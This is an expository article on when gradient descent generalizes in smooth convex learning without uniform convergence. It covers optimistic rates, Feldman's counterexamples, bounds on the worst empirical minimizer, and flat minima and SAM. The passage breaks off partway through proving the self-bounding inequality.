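# Does gradient descent generalize without uniform convergence? Fast rates for smooth convex learning and what they require

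## The learning problem and what counts as a fast rate

Gradient descent fits a model to data by repeatedly moving the model's parameters in the direction that most quickly lowers the average error on the training examples. Generalization is how well the fitted model predicts new examples. The classical explanation of generalization is uniform convergence, which means that training error and true error are close for every candidate model at once. When a model has more parameters than there are training examples, uniform convergence can fail, but gradient descent may still learn well. The question is under what conditions this can be proved, and how fast the error then falls as the number of examples grows.

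Learning theorists often study the question in stochastic convex optimization, where the loss on each example is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the parameters. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, argue that this setting already captures the main parts of the question, even though a convex function has no bad local minima to get stuck in. They construct a problem in which the only minimizer of the training loss predicts badly on new data, although other algorithms can learn it from the same number of examples.

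Gradient descent can generalize without uniform convergence when the loss is smooth and convex. If some choice of parameters has almost no error, the excess error of gradient descent falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples, and the bound does not depend on the number of parameters. The guarantee covers particular algorithms run for particular lengths of time. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2025) notes in its summary of current results that full-batch and stochastic gradient descent both reach the 1/n rate after n steps, while an arbitrary minimizer of the training loss can fail in the same setting.

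### Least squares as a running example

Let each example z be a pair (x, y), where x is a list of d numbers and y is the number to predict. For instance, x could hold measurements of a house and y its price, both rescaled so that ‖x‖ ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1. A parameter vector w predicts the inner product ⟨w, x⟩, and the loss is the squared error

f(w, z) = (⟨w, x⟩ − y)².

The n training examples z₁, …, zₙ come independently from an unknown distribution. Two averages of the loss matter. The population risk F(w) is the expected loss on a new example, and the training loss (or empirical risk) F_S(w) is the average over the examples at hand:

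F(w) = E[f(w, z)],  F_S(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(w, zᵢ).

The generalization gap at w is F(w) − F_S(w), though some authors use the opposite sign. The excess risk is F(w) − F*, where F* is the lowest attainable population risk. If w has training loss 0.02 and population risk 0.05, and F* is 0.04, the gap is 0.03 and the excess risk is 0.01. A small gap does not prove that an algorithm has learned. An algorithm that ignores the data and always outputs w = 0 has almost no gap when n is large, but it may have a large excess risk.

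A function f is convex if, for any two points u and v and any α between 0 and 1,

f(αu + (1 − α)v) ≤ αf(u) + (1 − α)f(v).

The squared loss is convex in w because it is a convex function of ⟨w, x⟩, which is linear in w. Averaging preserves convexity, so F and F_S are convex too.

Convexity alone does not make a problem learnable, even with one parameter. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove this with the squared loss (wx − y)² and two distributions, P and Q. Under P, every example has x = μ and y = −1, where μ is about 0.005/n and n is the number of training examples, so w = −1/μ has zero risk. Q is the same except that, with probability μ, an example has x = 1 and y = 0. With probability at least 99%, a training set from Q contains none of these rare examples and is identical to one from P. If the algorithm then outputs a w below −1/(2μ), its risk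 under Q is at least 1/(4μ), roughly 50n, while w = 0 has risk below 1. If it outputs any other w, its risk under P is at least 1/4. More data does not help, because μ can shrink as n grows.

The trouble comes from solutions that lie arbitrarily far away, so the guarantees depend on B, the distance from the starting point to the best solution w*. If gradient descent starts at w = 0, B is the norm of w*.

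### Smooth and Lipschitz losses

Besides convexity and a finite B, the theory needs some control on how abruptly the loss can change. A loss is L-Lipschitz if its value changes by at most L times the distance moved, and β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. For the squared loss the gradient is

∇f(w, z) = 2(⟨w, x⟩ − y)x.

Moving from w to v changes this gradient by 2⟨v − w, x⟩x, which has norm at most 2‖x‖²‖v − w‖. The loss is therefore 2‖x‖²-smooth, and with ‖x‖ ≤ 1 we can take β = 2. For general β, *Convex Learning Problems* (Wu, 2019) gives the correct condition on the inputs, ‖x‖² ≤ β/2. The corresponding example in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook omits the square, which makes no difference at β = 2.

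The squared loss is not Lipschitz over the whole space, since its gradient grows without limit as the prediction gets worse. Inside the ball ‖w‖ ≤ B, the prediction error is at most B + 1, so the loss is Lipschitz there with L = 2(B + 1). Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010) point out in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* that putting such an L into the classical Lipschitz bound gives an excess risk of order B²/√n for unit-length inputs, a result they call "very disappointing". One of their aims was to work with β directly.

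Four common losses compare as follows. The labels for logistic and hinge loss are +1 and −1.

| Loss | Value on an example | Smooth? | Lipschitz? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | (⟨w, x⟩ − y)² | Yes, β = 2‖x‖² | Only on bounded sets |
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩)) | Yes, β = ‖x‖²/4 | Yes, L = ‖x‖ |
| Absolute | Distance between ⟨w, x⟩ and y | No, kink at a perfect prediction | Yes, L = ‖x‖ |
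| Hinge | max{0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩} | No, kink at y⟨w, x⟩ = 1 | Yes, L = ‖x‖ |

The absolute loss has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to +1, so no finite β satisfies the smoothness condition. Gradient descent can still run on losses with kinks by using a subgradient, the slope of any line that touches the graph at that point and never goes above it. But the steps do not shrink as the predictions become accurate. With a non-negative smooth loss, the steps must shrink as the loss approaches zero, because the squared gradient norm is at most 2β times the loss.

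### Three versions of gradient descent

All three algorithms usually start at w = 0, and all use a step size η. They differ in which examples they use to compute the gradient.

Full-batch gradient descent (GD) uses all n examples at every step and repeats the update T times:

w ← w − η∇F_S(w).

One-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes the examples in order, uses each of them once and stops after T = n steps:

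w ← w − η∇f(w, z_t),  t = 1, …, n.

Multi-pass SGD also uses one example per step, but it comes back to the same examples and can run for any number of steps:

w ← w − η∇f(w, z_i),  with a new index i at each step.

The index i may be a fresh random draw from 1 to n at each step, or the algorithm may shuffle the examples and cycle through them. The output is the last w or, in many of the theorems, the average of all the w's. In the running example, an SGD step adds 2η(y − ⟨w, x⟩)x to w, a multiple of the input that grows with the current prediction error. With n = 10,000, one pass of SGD requires 10,000 single-example gradients, while the same number of GD steps requires 100 million.

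How far training has gone depends on the product ηT, called the training horizon. For example, 1,000 steps of size 0.1 and 10,000 steps of size 0.01 go about equally far. In least squares, each GD step multiplies the remaining distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ along a direction in which F_S has curvature λ. After T steps, the distance has been multiplied by (1 − ηλ)^T, which is close to exp(−ληT) when ηλ is small. With η = 1/2 and T = 10,000, the horizon is 5,000, so GD has essentially finished fitting the directions with curvature well above 1/5,000 and has hardly begun on those well below it.

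Theoretical results also depend on the horizon. In *Generalization Lower Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Zhang, Teng and Zhang (2025) find that the known upper bounds on excess risk in terms of η and T are tight when a perfect solution exists and ηT is at most of order n.

### Two ways to bound the excess risk

Write ŵ for the output of training. Its expected excess risk splits into two parts:

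E[F(ŵ)] − F* = E[F(ŵ) − F_S(ŵ)] + E[F_S(ŵ) − F_S(w*)].

This works because w* does not depend on the training set, so the expected value of F_S(w*) is exactly F*. The first part is the expected generalization gap. The second is at most the optimization error, the amount by which F_S(ŵ) exceeds the lowest training loss possible. So in expectation

excess risk ≤ generalization gap + optimization error.

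*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016) uses this split to analyse SGD over many passes. More training lowers the optimization error, but the paper's bound on the gap grows with ηT, so the best guarantee balances the two. The paper bounds the gap through algorithmic stability, the property that replacing one training example changes the output little. Uniform convergence is the older way to bound the gap, but *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) notes that in several standard convex problems it gives a bound worse by a factor of order √d.

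A proof can also avoid bounding the gap. One-pass SGD uses each example only once, so its gradient is, on average, the gradient of the population risk F at the current w. The algorithm therefore minimizes F itself, with noisy gradients, and the classical analysis does not involve the training loss. For convex L-Lipschitz losses and a suitable step size, the expected excess risk is at most BL/√n. The argument fails on a second pass because w already depends on the examples used to compute the gradients.

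Some excess risk bounds cannot be proved by bounding the generalization gap separately. *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Koren, Livni and colleagues, 2022) constructs a convex problem in which one-pass SGD has excess risk of order 1/√n, as theory predicts, while its training loss stays a constant amount above the minimum however large n is. The output does worse on the examples it trained on than on new ones. In the split above, the generalization gap is a negative constant and the second part is a positive constant, and they nearly cancel. A proof that bounds the size of each part separately therefore cannot show that the excess risk goes to zero. The construction is extreme, with losses that are far from smooth and a dimension exponential in n. For smooth Lipschitz losses, the stability bound of Hardt and colleagues shows that the gap after one pass is at most of order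 1/√n at the standard step size.

### Slow, fast and optimistic rates

A slow rate is an excess risk that falls like 1/√n, and a fast rate is one that falls like 1/n or faster. Ignoring constants, reaching an excess risk of 0.001 takes a million examples at the 1/√n rate and a thousand at the 1/n rate. Halving the excess risk takes four times as much data at the 1/√n rate and twice as much at the 1/n rate.

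Most of the guarantees for smooth losses lie between the two. Their typical form, which Srebro and colleagues call an optimistic rate, is

βB²/n + √(βB²F*/n).

If F* is zero, only the fast term remains. The slow term grows with F*, equals the fast term at F* = βB²/n, and is larger above that value. The next table evaluates the expression with βB² = 1 and no other constants.

| Best possible risk F* | Bound at n = 10,000 | Examples needed for a bound of 0.001 |
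|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | about 1,400 |
| 0.01 | 0.0011 | about 12,000 |
| 1 | 0.0101 | about 1,000,000 |

Most of the benefit thus doesn't require a perfect solution. Srebro and colleagues show that the number of examples needed grows like 1/ε as long as the desired excess risk ε is not much smaller than F*, and like 1/ε² only when ε is much smaller. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) reports the same pattern for a variant of SGD in which each step carries over part of the previous one. Over arbitrarily many passes, this variant's excess risk is of order √(F*/n), improving to 1/n when F* is below 1/n.

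The slow term is not just a weakness of the proofs. With the squared loss, if F* is above zero and the dimension can grow with n, Srebro and colleagues show that an error of order √(F*/n) is unavoidable. (In a fixed dimension the squared loss always allows a rate of 1/n, but with a constant that grows with d.)

F* = 0 is also not enough for a fast rate without smoothness. In another of their constructions, x is one of 2n coordinate directions, chosen at random, and the label for direction i is either +1/√n or −1/√n, with a sign unknown in advance. A linear predictor can fit every label exactly. But n training examples cover at most n of the 2n directions, and no algorithm can do better than guess the sign for a direction it has not seen. Under the absolute loss, the error on each unseen direction is at least 1/√n on average, so the total risk is at least 1/(2√n), or 0.005 at n = 10,000. Under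 the squared loss, an algorithm that fits the directions it has seen and leaves the other weights at zero has a loss of only 1/n on each unseen direction, so its risk is at most 1/n, or 0.0001 at the same n.

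## Uniform convergence, and why zero training loss does not suffice

To define uniform convergence precisely, take the unit ball, meaning all w with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, and find the candidate whose training loss is furthest from its population risk. Uniform convergence over the ball holds if this largest gap,

sup { |F(w) − F_S(w)| : ‖w‖ ≤ 1 },

goes to zero in expectation as n grows, at a rate that is the same for every distribution of examples. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, give the same definition for arbitrary sets of candidates.

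If w is fixed before the data are drawn, F_S(w) is an average of n independent losses with mean F(w), so it is typically within about 1/√n of F(w). This calculation does not apply when training uses the data to choose w. Uniform convergence avoids the problem by bounding the gap between F_S(w) and F(w) simultaneously for every w the algorithm might choose.

If the largest gap is at most ε/2, then every minimizer ŵ of the training loss over the ball (an empirical risk minimizer) has excess risk at most ε:

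F(ŵ) ≤ F_S(ŵ) + ε/2 ≤ F_S(w*) + ε/2 ≤ F(w*) + ε.

The first and last steps use the bound on the gap at ŵ and at w*, and the middle step holds because ŵ has the lowest training loss. The argument does not depend on how the algorithm found ŵ.

In binary classification and in regression with bounded functions, a problem is also learnable only if uniform convergence holds. Uniform convergence holds for linear prediction as well. *Stochastic Convex Optimization*, by Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, gives a dimension-free bound of order BRL√(log(1/δ)/n) on the largest gap between training and population loss over the ball of radius B, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here R is the largest norm of an input and L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the prediction. Least squares on a bounded set therefore has uniform convergence at the slow 1/√n rate, and the failures below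 need losses that depend on w through more than one inner product ⟨w, x⟩.

For general convex Lipschitz losses, the standard proof covers the ball with small balls of radius about ε/L. The loss hardly changes inside a small ball, so the proof only needs to control the gap at the centres. There are about (LB/ε)^d centres, and each has a gap above ε with a probability that falls exponentially in nε². These probabilities add up to a small total once n is larger than about d/ε², ignoring constants and logarithms, so the largest gap is at most of order √(d/n). The dimension enters through the number of centres, and it was natural to hope that convexity would allow a better proof.

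### A learnable problem without uniform convergence

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that no such proof exists. Their problem is to find the centre of a distribution from vectors with missing coordinates. Each example consists of a vector x and a list α of d zeros and ones, where αᵢ = 1 means that coordinate i is visible. The loss is the distance from w to x over the visible coordinates:

f(w, (x, α)) = √( Σᵢ αᵢ(wᵢ − xᵢ)² ).

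This loss is convex and 1-Lipschitz. Let x always be zero, and let each αᵢ be an independent fair coin flip. The best solution is w = 0, with zero risk.

A given coordinate stays hidden in all n examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If there are 2ⁿ coordinates, at least one stays hidden with probability more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Let j be a hidden coordinate and eⱼ the unit vector along it. No training example reveals coordinate j, so eⱼ has zero training loss. A new example reveals it with probability 1/2, so eⱼ has population risk 1/2. In infinite dimension, some coordinate stays hidden with probability one, however large n is.

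The problem is still learnable, because the 1/√n guarantee for one-pass SGD does not depend on the dimension. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that a problem can be learnable even when uniform convergence fails and some minimizers of the training loss generalize poorly. They found that a problem is learnable if and only if some stable learning rule nearly minimizes the training loss.

One could object that eⱼ is a perverse choice when w = 0 also has zero training loss. To answer this, the paper adds the small term 0.01·Σᵢ 2⁻ⁱ(wᵢ − 1)² to every loss in the infinite-dimensional version. The minimizer of the training loss is then unique. It lies on the boundary of the ball and has risk at least 1/2, while w = 0 has risk 0.01. (The example by Burla and Livni, mentioned earlier, has a unique bad minimizer in dimension only 6n.)

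Uniform convergence can also fail when minimizing the training loss works well. Adding (λ/2)‖w‖² to each loss in the missing-coordinates problem makes the minimizer unique and reduces its expected excess risk to order 1/(λn). But the added term is the same in F and F_S, so the gap between them at eⱼ is still 1/2.

### Feldman's construction

With 100 examples, a dimension of 2ⁿ means about 10³⁰ parameters, so the result left open whether uniform convergence might work in dimensions that occur in practice. *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) reduced the dimension to 6n.

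The missing-coordinates problem uses perpendicular directions, and d-dimensional space has only d of those. Feldman allows smaller angles. It is possible to choose at least 2^(d/6) unit vectors such that any two of them have inner product at most 1/2, which means that they are at least 60 degrees apart. Call this set U. Each example is a random subset V of U that includes every direction with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Its loss is

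g_V(w) = max{ 1/2, max over u in V of ⟨u, w⟩ }.

The loss is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions, and it is 1-Lipschitz because every u has length one. At w = 0 the loss is always 1/2, the lowest possible value. At a direction u in U, the loss is 1 if V includes u and 1/2 otherwise, since all the other directions have inner product at most 1/2 with u. The population risk at u is therefore 3/4.

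With n examples, a given direction is missing from all the training subsets with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The probability that no direction is missing from all of them is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^|U| ≤ exp(−2⁻ⁿ · 2^(d/6)),

which is at most 1/e when n ≤ d/6. So with probability at least 63% there is an unseen direction u. It has training loss 1/2, which makes it a minimizer, and excess risk 1/4. With 600 parameters and 100 examples there are at least 2¹⁰⁰ directions, and this is enough for one of them to escape 100 rounds of coin flips.

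Writing down such a loss could take 2^(d/6) bits, which may seem unrealistic. Feldman gives another version with only d/2 different losses, each computable in time proportional to d. The directions are the codewords of an error-correcting code for messages of d/2 bits, and loss i penalizes the codewords whose message has a 1 in position i. After at most d/4 examples, consider the codeword whose message has a 0 in each position whose loss appears in the training set and a 1 everywhere else. This codeword minimizes the training loss, but at least half of the possible losses penalize it, so its excess risk is at least a constant.

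Adding an ℓ₁ penalty, a multiple of the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, does not help in general either. Feldman shifts the construction to a region where all the parameters are positive. The penalty is linear there, so a linear term in the losses can cancel it.

The same family of losses gives a lower bound on the gap when n is larger than d/6 and every direction may well have appeared. The training loss at u is 1/2 plus half the fraction of examples that include u. This fraction is an average of n fair coin flips, so for a single direction it is usually within about 1/√n of one half. But it exceeds one half by at least 2ε with probability at least 2^(−cnε²) for some constant c, and there are 2^(d/6) independent directions. Some direction therefore probably deviates this much as long as cnε² ≤ d/6, which makes the largest gap at least of order √(d/n). This matches the covering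 bound up to logarithms, so convexity improves the worst-case rate of uniform convergence by at most a logarithmic factor.

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020) note in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* that this dependence on d makes the approach vacuous in the high-dimensional problems common today. The losses above lie between 1/2 and 1 on the ball, so a gap bound of 1/2 or more is uninformative, and √(d/n) reaches 1/2 when d = n/4.

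### The smooth and realizable version

The losses so far have kinks, and the fast rates require smoothness. Feldman therefore gives a smooth version. Let ν(a) = a² for positive a and ν(a) = 0 otherwise, and replace the loss by

h_V(w) = Σ over u in V of ν(⟨u, w⟩ − 7/8).

This loss is convex and non-negative. It is zero except in small caps at the edge of the ball, one around each direction in V. The caps do not overlap. If ⟨u, w⟩ > 7/8 and ‖w‖ ≤ 1, then

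‖u − w‖² < 1 + 1 − 2·(7/8) = 1/4,

so w is within 1/2 of u. Two directions that are at least 60 degrees apart are at least 1 apart in distance, and no w can be within 1/2 of both. At most one term of the sum is non-zero at any point of the ball. Inside a cap the gradient is 2(⟨u, w⟩ − 7/8)u, with norm at most 1/4.

Every loss is zero at w = 0, so the problem is realizable and F* = 0. At a direction u, the loss is (1/8)² = 1/64 if V includes u and zero otherwise, so the population risk is 1/128. As before, if n ≤ d/6, then with probability at least 63% there is an unseen direction, which has zero training loss but population risk 1/128.

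The population risk of 1/128 looks small only because the losses are small. At most one cap contributes at any point, so the population risk is at most half of 1/64, or 1/128, everywhere in the ball. The unseen direction therefore has zero training loss and the highest population risk of all the candidates.

Feldman states that h_V is 1-smooth, but the formula as printed makes it 2-smooth. Between (7/8)u and u, a distance of 1/8, the gradient of a cap grows from zero to norm 1/4, twice the distance moved. Halving the loss makes it 1-smooth and lowers the risk of the bad minimizer from 1/128 to 1/256, which doesn't change the conclusion.

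Gradient descent solves this problem. At w = 0 all the inner products are zero, which is below 7/8, so the gradient of every loss is zero. GD and both kinds of SGD therefore stay at the origin, where the population risk is zero. Feldman remarks that an algorithm that always outputs the origin also solves the problem in the original construction.

Suppose GD starts at one of the directions u, chosen before the data are drawn, instead of at a solution. A fraction p of the training examples, about half, include u. Each GD step multiplies the distance ⟨u, w⟩ − 7/8 by 1 − 2ηp, so w moves back along u to the edge of the cap, where the population risk is zero. GD would get stuck at a bad minimizer only if it started inside the cap of a direction missing from the training set, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ for a starting point fixed in advance. Almost every training set has bad minimizers, but their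 location depends on the training set, and nothing in the updates directs GD toward them.

The 1/n rate for gradient descent assumes smoothness, non-negativity and F* = 0. Feldman's example satisfies all three, so these assumptions do not guarantee uniform convergence or that every minimizer of the training loss generalizes. Any proof of the fast rate therefore has to use some property of the algorithm.

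### How bad the worst minimizer can be

Uniform convergence can fail even when every minimizer of the training loss generalizes, because the largest gap between training and population loss may occur at a w whose training loss is far from minimal. An algorithm that minimizes the training loss would not choose such a w. *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff, 2023) shows that for convex 1-Lipschitz losses on the unit ball, the excess risk of the worst minimizer is at most of order d/n + 1/√n, up to logarithms. A lower bound by Feldman matches this.

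The next table compares the requirements, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| What should hold | Error with n examples | Examples needed for error 0.01 when d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Small gap everywhere in the ball | √(d/n) | 10,000,000 |
| Low risk for every minimizer of the training loss | d/n + 1/√n | 110,000 |
| Low risk for one-pass SGD | 1/√n | 10,000 |

Carmon and colleagues use coin flips to explain the improvement from d/ε² to d/ε examples. Telling a coin with bias 1/2 + ε from one with bias 1/2 − ε takes about 1/ε² flips. Telling a coin with bias ε from one with bias 2ε takes only about 1/ε flips, because the flips of a coin that rarely lands heads have little variance.

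To find the rare coin in the learning problem, assume for simplicity that the losses are differentiable and that w* lies inside the ball, so that ∇F(w*) = 0. For each example, let

D_z(w) = f(w, z) − f(w*, z) − ⟨∇f(w*, z), w − w*⟩.

This quantity, the Bregman divergence, is the height of the loss at w above its tangent at w*. It is non-negative because the loss is convex, and here it is at most 4. Its expected value is the excess risk F(w) − F*, since the tangent terms average to zero. If w has excess risk 2ε, then D_z(w) has mean 2ε. Because D_z(w) is also bounded and non-negative, the probability that its average over the training set is below ε is exponentially small in εn. About (1/ε)^d centres cover the ball, so of order d/ε examples, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough to detect every w with excess risk of at least 2ε.

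The remaining term is the average of the tangent terms over the training set. It involves the training gradient only at w*, where the gradient's norm is about 1/√n in any dimension, and this produces the 1/√n term in the bound. The theorem also covers approximate minimizers. With enough examples, the probability is at least 3/4 that every w whose training loss is within ε of that of w* has excess risk at most 40ε.

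The difference between the two rates is largest when d is well below n. If d = √n, every minimizer has excess risk of order 1/√n, up to logarithms, while the uniform convergence bound is the larger n^(−1/4). Once d reaches n, both bounds are vacuous.

For the matching lower bound, Feldman puts each direction in V with probability 2ε instead of 1/2. An unseen direction then has excess risk of only ε, but some direction is likely to stay unseen while n ≤ d/(32ε). The same change works for the smooth losses. If V includes each direction with probability α, an unseen direction has risk α/64, and one probably exists while n ≤ d/(16α). Choosing α = d/(16n) gives a minimizer with zero training loss and risk d/(1024n). In smooth realizable problems, the worst minimizer can therefore have risk of order d/n, whereas gradient descent has risk of order 1/n in any dimension.

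### Flat minima

A common reply is that the bad minimizers are sharp. Since the 1990s, many researchers have associated good generalization with flat minima, where the training loss stays low if the parameters move a little, and poor generalization with sharp ones. If training tends to end in flat minima, the bad sharp ones would not matter much.

Feldman's smooth example already casts doubt on this reply. Let the bad minimizer u be an unseen direction, and let v be a vector of length at most 3/8. The inner product of u + v with any other direction in U is at most 1/2 + 3/8 = 7/8, so the training loss at u + v is still zero. The training loss is therefore flat around u to a distance of at least 3/8. However, it is flat around the origin to a distance of 7/8, so choosing the flattest minimum would correctly select the origin in this example.

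Schliserman and colleagues remove this way out. They call a minimizer ρ-flat if the loss is zero at every point within distance ρ of it, which is about the strongest definition possible. Their examples are lists z of 2ⁿ random bits, and w has one extra coordinate, w₀. For any ρ up to 1/2 the loss is

f(w, z) = ½ · max{ √(Σᵢ zᵢwᵢ² + w₀²) − ρ, 0 }².

The loss is convex, 1-Lipschitz and 1-smooth on the unit ball, and the problem is realizable. With probability at least 1/2, there is a coordinate I where every training example has a zero bit. The training loss does not depend on that coordinate, so it is no higher around the unit vector e_I than around the origin. e_I is therefore ρ-flat, and for every radius r it minimizes the worst training loss within distance r. But half of all new examples have a one in coordinate I, and the population risk of e_I is at least (1 − ρ)²/4, which is at least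 1/16.

A sharp minimizer of the same training loss has zero population risk. It lies at distance ρ from the origin along the extra coordinate, at the edge of the flat region. Moving a further δ in that direction raises the loss by δ²/2, the steepest increase that a 1-smooth loss allows at a minimum. The theorem proves that zero training loss and flatness together do not imply low risk. Although the sharp minimizer in this example is better than the bad flat one, the theorem does not prove that flatness is harmful, because there are also good flat minimizers, such as the origin.

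An algorithm that looks for flat minima can still find one that generalizes poorly. Sharpness-aware gradient descent (SA-GD) finds the point with the highest training loss within distance r of w, computes the gradient there, and applies the step to w. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is an approximation that needs less computation, because it estimates the highest point by moving a distance r along the normalized gradient. Schliserman and colleagues construct smooth realizable problems in which the population risk of SA-GD after T steps is at least of order η²(r − ρ)²T. If the step size η is constant and r exceeds ρ by about 1/√T, this bound stays constant as T grows. Under the same settings, the training loss falls like 1/T even at the worst point within distance r, so SA-GD does reach a flat minimum.

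In the SA-GD construction, the random bits become random signs, and an example penalizes movement along a coordinate only in the direction of its sign there. With probability above one half, there is a position where every training example has sign +1. The problem contains T copies of the coordinate at that position. At each step, the worst nearby point can lie in the positive direction of a fresh copy, and SA-GD then moves w by η(r − ρ) in the negative direction. No training example penalizes this move, but half of all new examples do. After T steps along T perpendicular coordinates, w is η(r − ρ)√T from the origin. Plain GD would stay at the origin, where the loss is zero.

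The proof for SAM requires a different construction, because the gradient at the origin is zero and cannot be normalized. The proof adds a term with a tiny gradient there, which the normalization scales up to length r. SAM can then have constant population risk when ρ = 0, again while the training loss goes to zero. In another example, SAM ends in a sharp minimum although a flat one exists.

These examples are worst cases. The dimension is 2ⁿT, and in the SA-GD example many nearby points tie for the highest loss, with the tie broken in whatever way suits the proof. The damage also depends on the radius r. For both methods, Schliserman and colleagues prove an upper bound of order β/n + βr²n after n steps with a step size of order 1/β, provided r is at most about ρ + 1/√n. This bound keeps the fast rate when r is at most of order 1/n. The results are therefore little evidence about whether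 SAM helps in neural networks. But they do show that flatness is not the general reason gradient descent succeeds on smooth convex problems, since plain GD has a 1/n guarantee on the same class of problems where flat minimizers and flatness-seeking methods can fail.

### What uniform convergence cannot certify

When d is larger than about n, uniform convergence over the unit ball cannot show that gradient descent generalizes. For some distributions, the largest gap between training and population loss over the ball stays above a constant, so no valid bound on that gap can be small. This holds for any algorithm, because the largest gap is a property of the ball and the losses.

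Choosing a smaller fixed ball does not repair the argument. In the missing-coordinates problem, the point reⱼ has zero training loss and risk r/2, so the gap over a ball of radius r is at least r/2 for every n. In a smooth version with the loss ½Σᵢ αᵢwᵢ², the gap at reⱼ is r²/4. Making this gap as small as 1/n would require the radius to shrink like 1/√n, and a ball that small may exclude the solution. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the right radius is close to zero if x is always zero, and 1 if x is always the unit vector e₁, so no radius chosen without knowing the distribution works for both.

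Keeping only the candidates with low population risk is not enough either. With the term (λ/2)‖w‖² added and λ below 1, the set of all w with excess risk at most ε contains the point εeⱼ, where the gap is ε/2 regardless of n.

These results do not rule out uniform convergence bounds over sets that shrink as n grows or that depend on the algorithm. In Feldman's smooth example, gradient descent from the origin always outputs w = 0. The gap is zero over the set containing only this point, but over the whole ball it equals the maximum population risk. For linear prediction, where even the bound over the full ball does not depend on the dimension, localized forms of uniform convergence give fast rates.

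## What low risk means, and how smoothness uses it

Papers on fast rates use at least five non-equivalent versions of the assumption that a perfect or nearly perfect solution exists, several of which are called "interpolation".

| Condition | Meaning | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Zero best risk | F* = 0 | Distribution |
| Common minimizer | One w* minimizes f(w, z) for every example z | Distribution |
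| No noise at the optimum | σ*² = E‖∇f(w*, z)‖² = 0 | Distribution |
| Zero minimum training loss | The minimum of F_S is 0 | Training set |
| Small training loss along the path | The average of F_S(w₁), …, F_S(w_T) is small | Training set and algorithm |

### Conditions on the distribution

Suppose the losses are non-negative and the best risk, F(w*), is zero. An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero, so w* has zero loss on every example, except perhaps on a set with probability zero. Since no loss can be lower than zero, w* is a common minimizer of the losses on all examples outside that set.

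A common minimizer does not imply F* = 0, because adding 1 to every loss raises F* by 1 without moving the minimizers. Gradient descent takes the same steps, but a bound that contains F* gets worse. Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search*, avoids this by measuring each loss from its own minimum. The corresponding quantity here is F* − E[min f(·, z)], which is zero exactly when there is a common minimizer. For the squared loss with x ≠ 0, each example has some w that fits it perfectly, so every minimum is zero, and F* = 0 exactly when there is a common minimizer.

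A common minimizer also implies σ* = 0, since the gradient of a differentiable function is zero at an unconstrained minimum. The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) proves that the converse holds for convex losses. The converse can fail without convexity, because a gradient can also be zero at a local maximum.

A constraint can also make σ*² positive, even when the same allowed w is best for every example. Suppose that every example has x = 1 and y = −1, and that w must lie in [0, 1]. The best allowed choice for every example is w = 0, but the loss (w + 1)² has slope 2 there, so σ*² = 2² = 4.

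F* can also be zero even if no w* attains it. The logistic loss is always positive, but if some unit vector u satisfies y⟨u, x⟩ ≥ γ > 0 on every example, the loss at w = cu goes to zero as c grows. *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond* (2022) studies losses of this kind. B is then infinite, but the optimistic rate also holds relative to any fixed w, with its norm in place of B and its risk in place of F*. Taking w = cu with c = log(n)/γ gives a risk of at most 1/n and a bound of order log²(n)/(γ²n), which is still a fast rate up to logarithmic factors.

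### Conditions on the training set

The handbook defines interpolation for a finite list of functions f₁, …, fₙ, which in machine learning are usually the losses on the training examples. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) defines it as σ* = 0 for the distribution that generates the examples. A theorem about fast convergence under interpolation therefore concerns training loss under the first definition and population risk under the second.

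If F(w*) = 0, then w* also has zero loss on the training examples, so the minimum training loss is zero. More generally, the expected minimum training loss is at most F*. The minimum of F_S is no larger than F_S(w*), whose expected value is F*, so

E[min F_S] ≤ E[F_S(w*)] = F(w*) = F*.

The inequality goes in only one direction because the minimizer of F_S, unlike w*, can adapt to the noise in the training set. Least squares shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the labels are a linear function of x plus independent noise with variance s², and the inputs are in general position. Then F* = s², while the expected minimum training loss is s²(1 − d/n) if n ≥ d, and zero if n ≤ d. With d = 500 parameters, this minimum is zero at n = 500, half of F* at n = 1,000 and 90% of F* at n = 5,000.

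Small loss along the path is a statement about the whole run. For GD with a step size of at most 1/β, the handbook's convergence proof gives

‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² ≤ ‖w_t − w*‖² − 2η(F_S(w_{t+1}) − F_S(w*)).

Summing this over T steps shows that the average training loss along the path is at most F_S(w*) + B²/(2ηT). If F* = 0 and B is finite, the average falls like 1/T. Zero minimum training loss alone does not guarantee a useful rate, because the nearest minimizer of the training loss may be very far away.

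### The self-bounding inequality

Smoothness turns a small loss into a small gradient. If f is β-smooth and non-negative on the whole space, then

‖∇f(w)‖² ≤ 2βf(w).

To prove this, take one gradient step of size 1/β from w, to the point v = w − (1/β)∇f(w). Smoothness bounds the loss at v by a quadratic:

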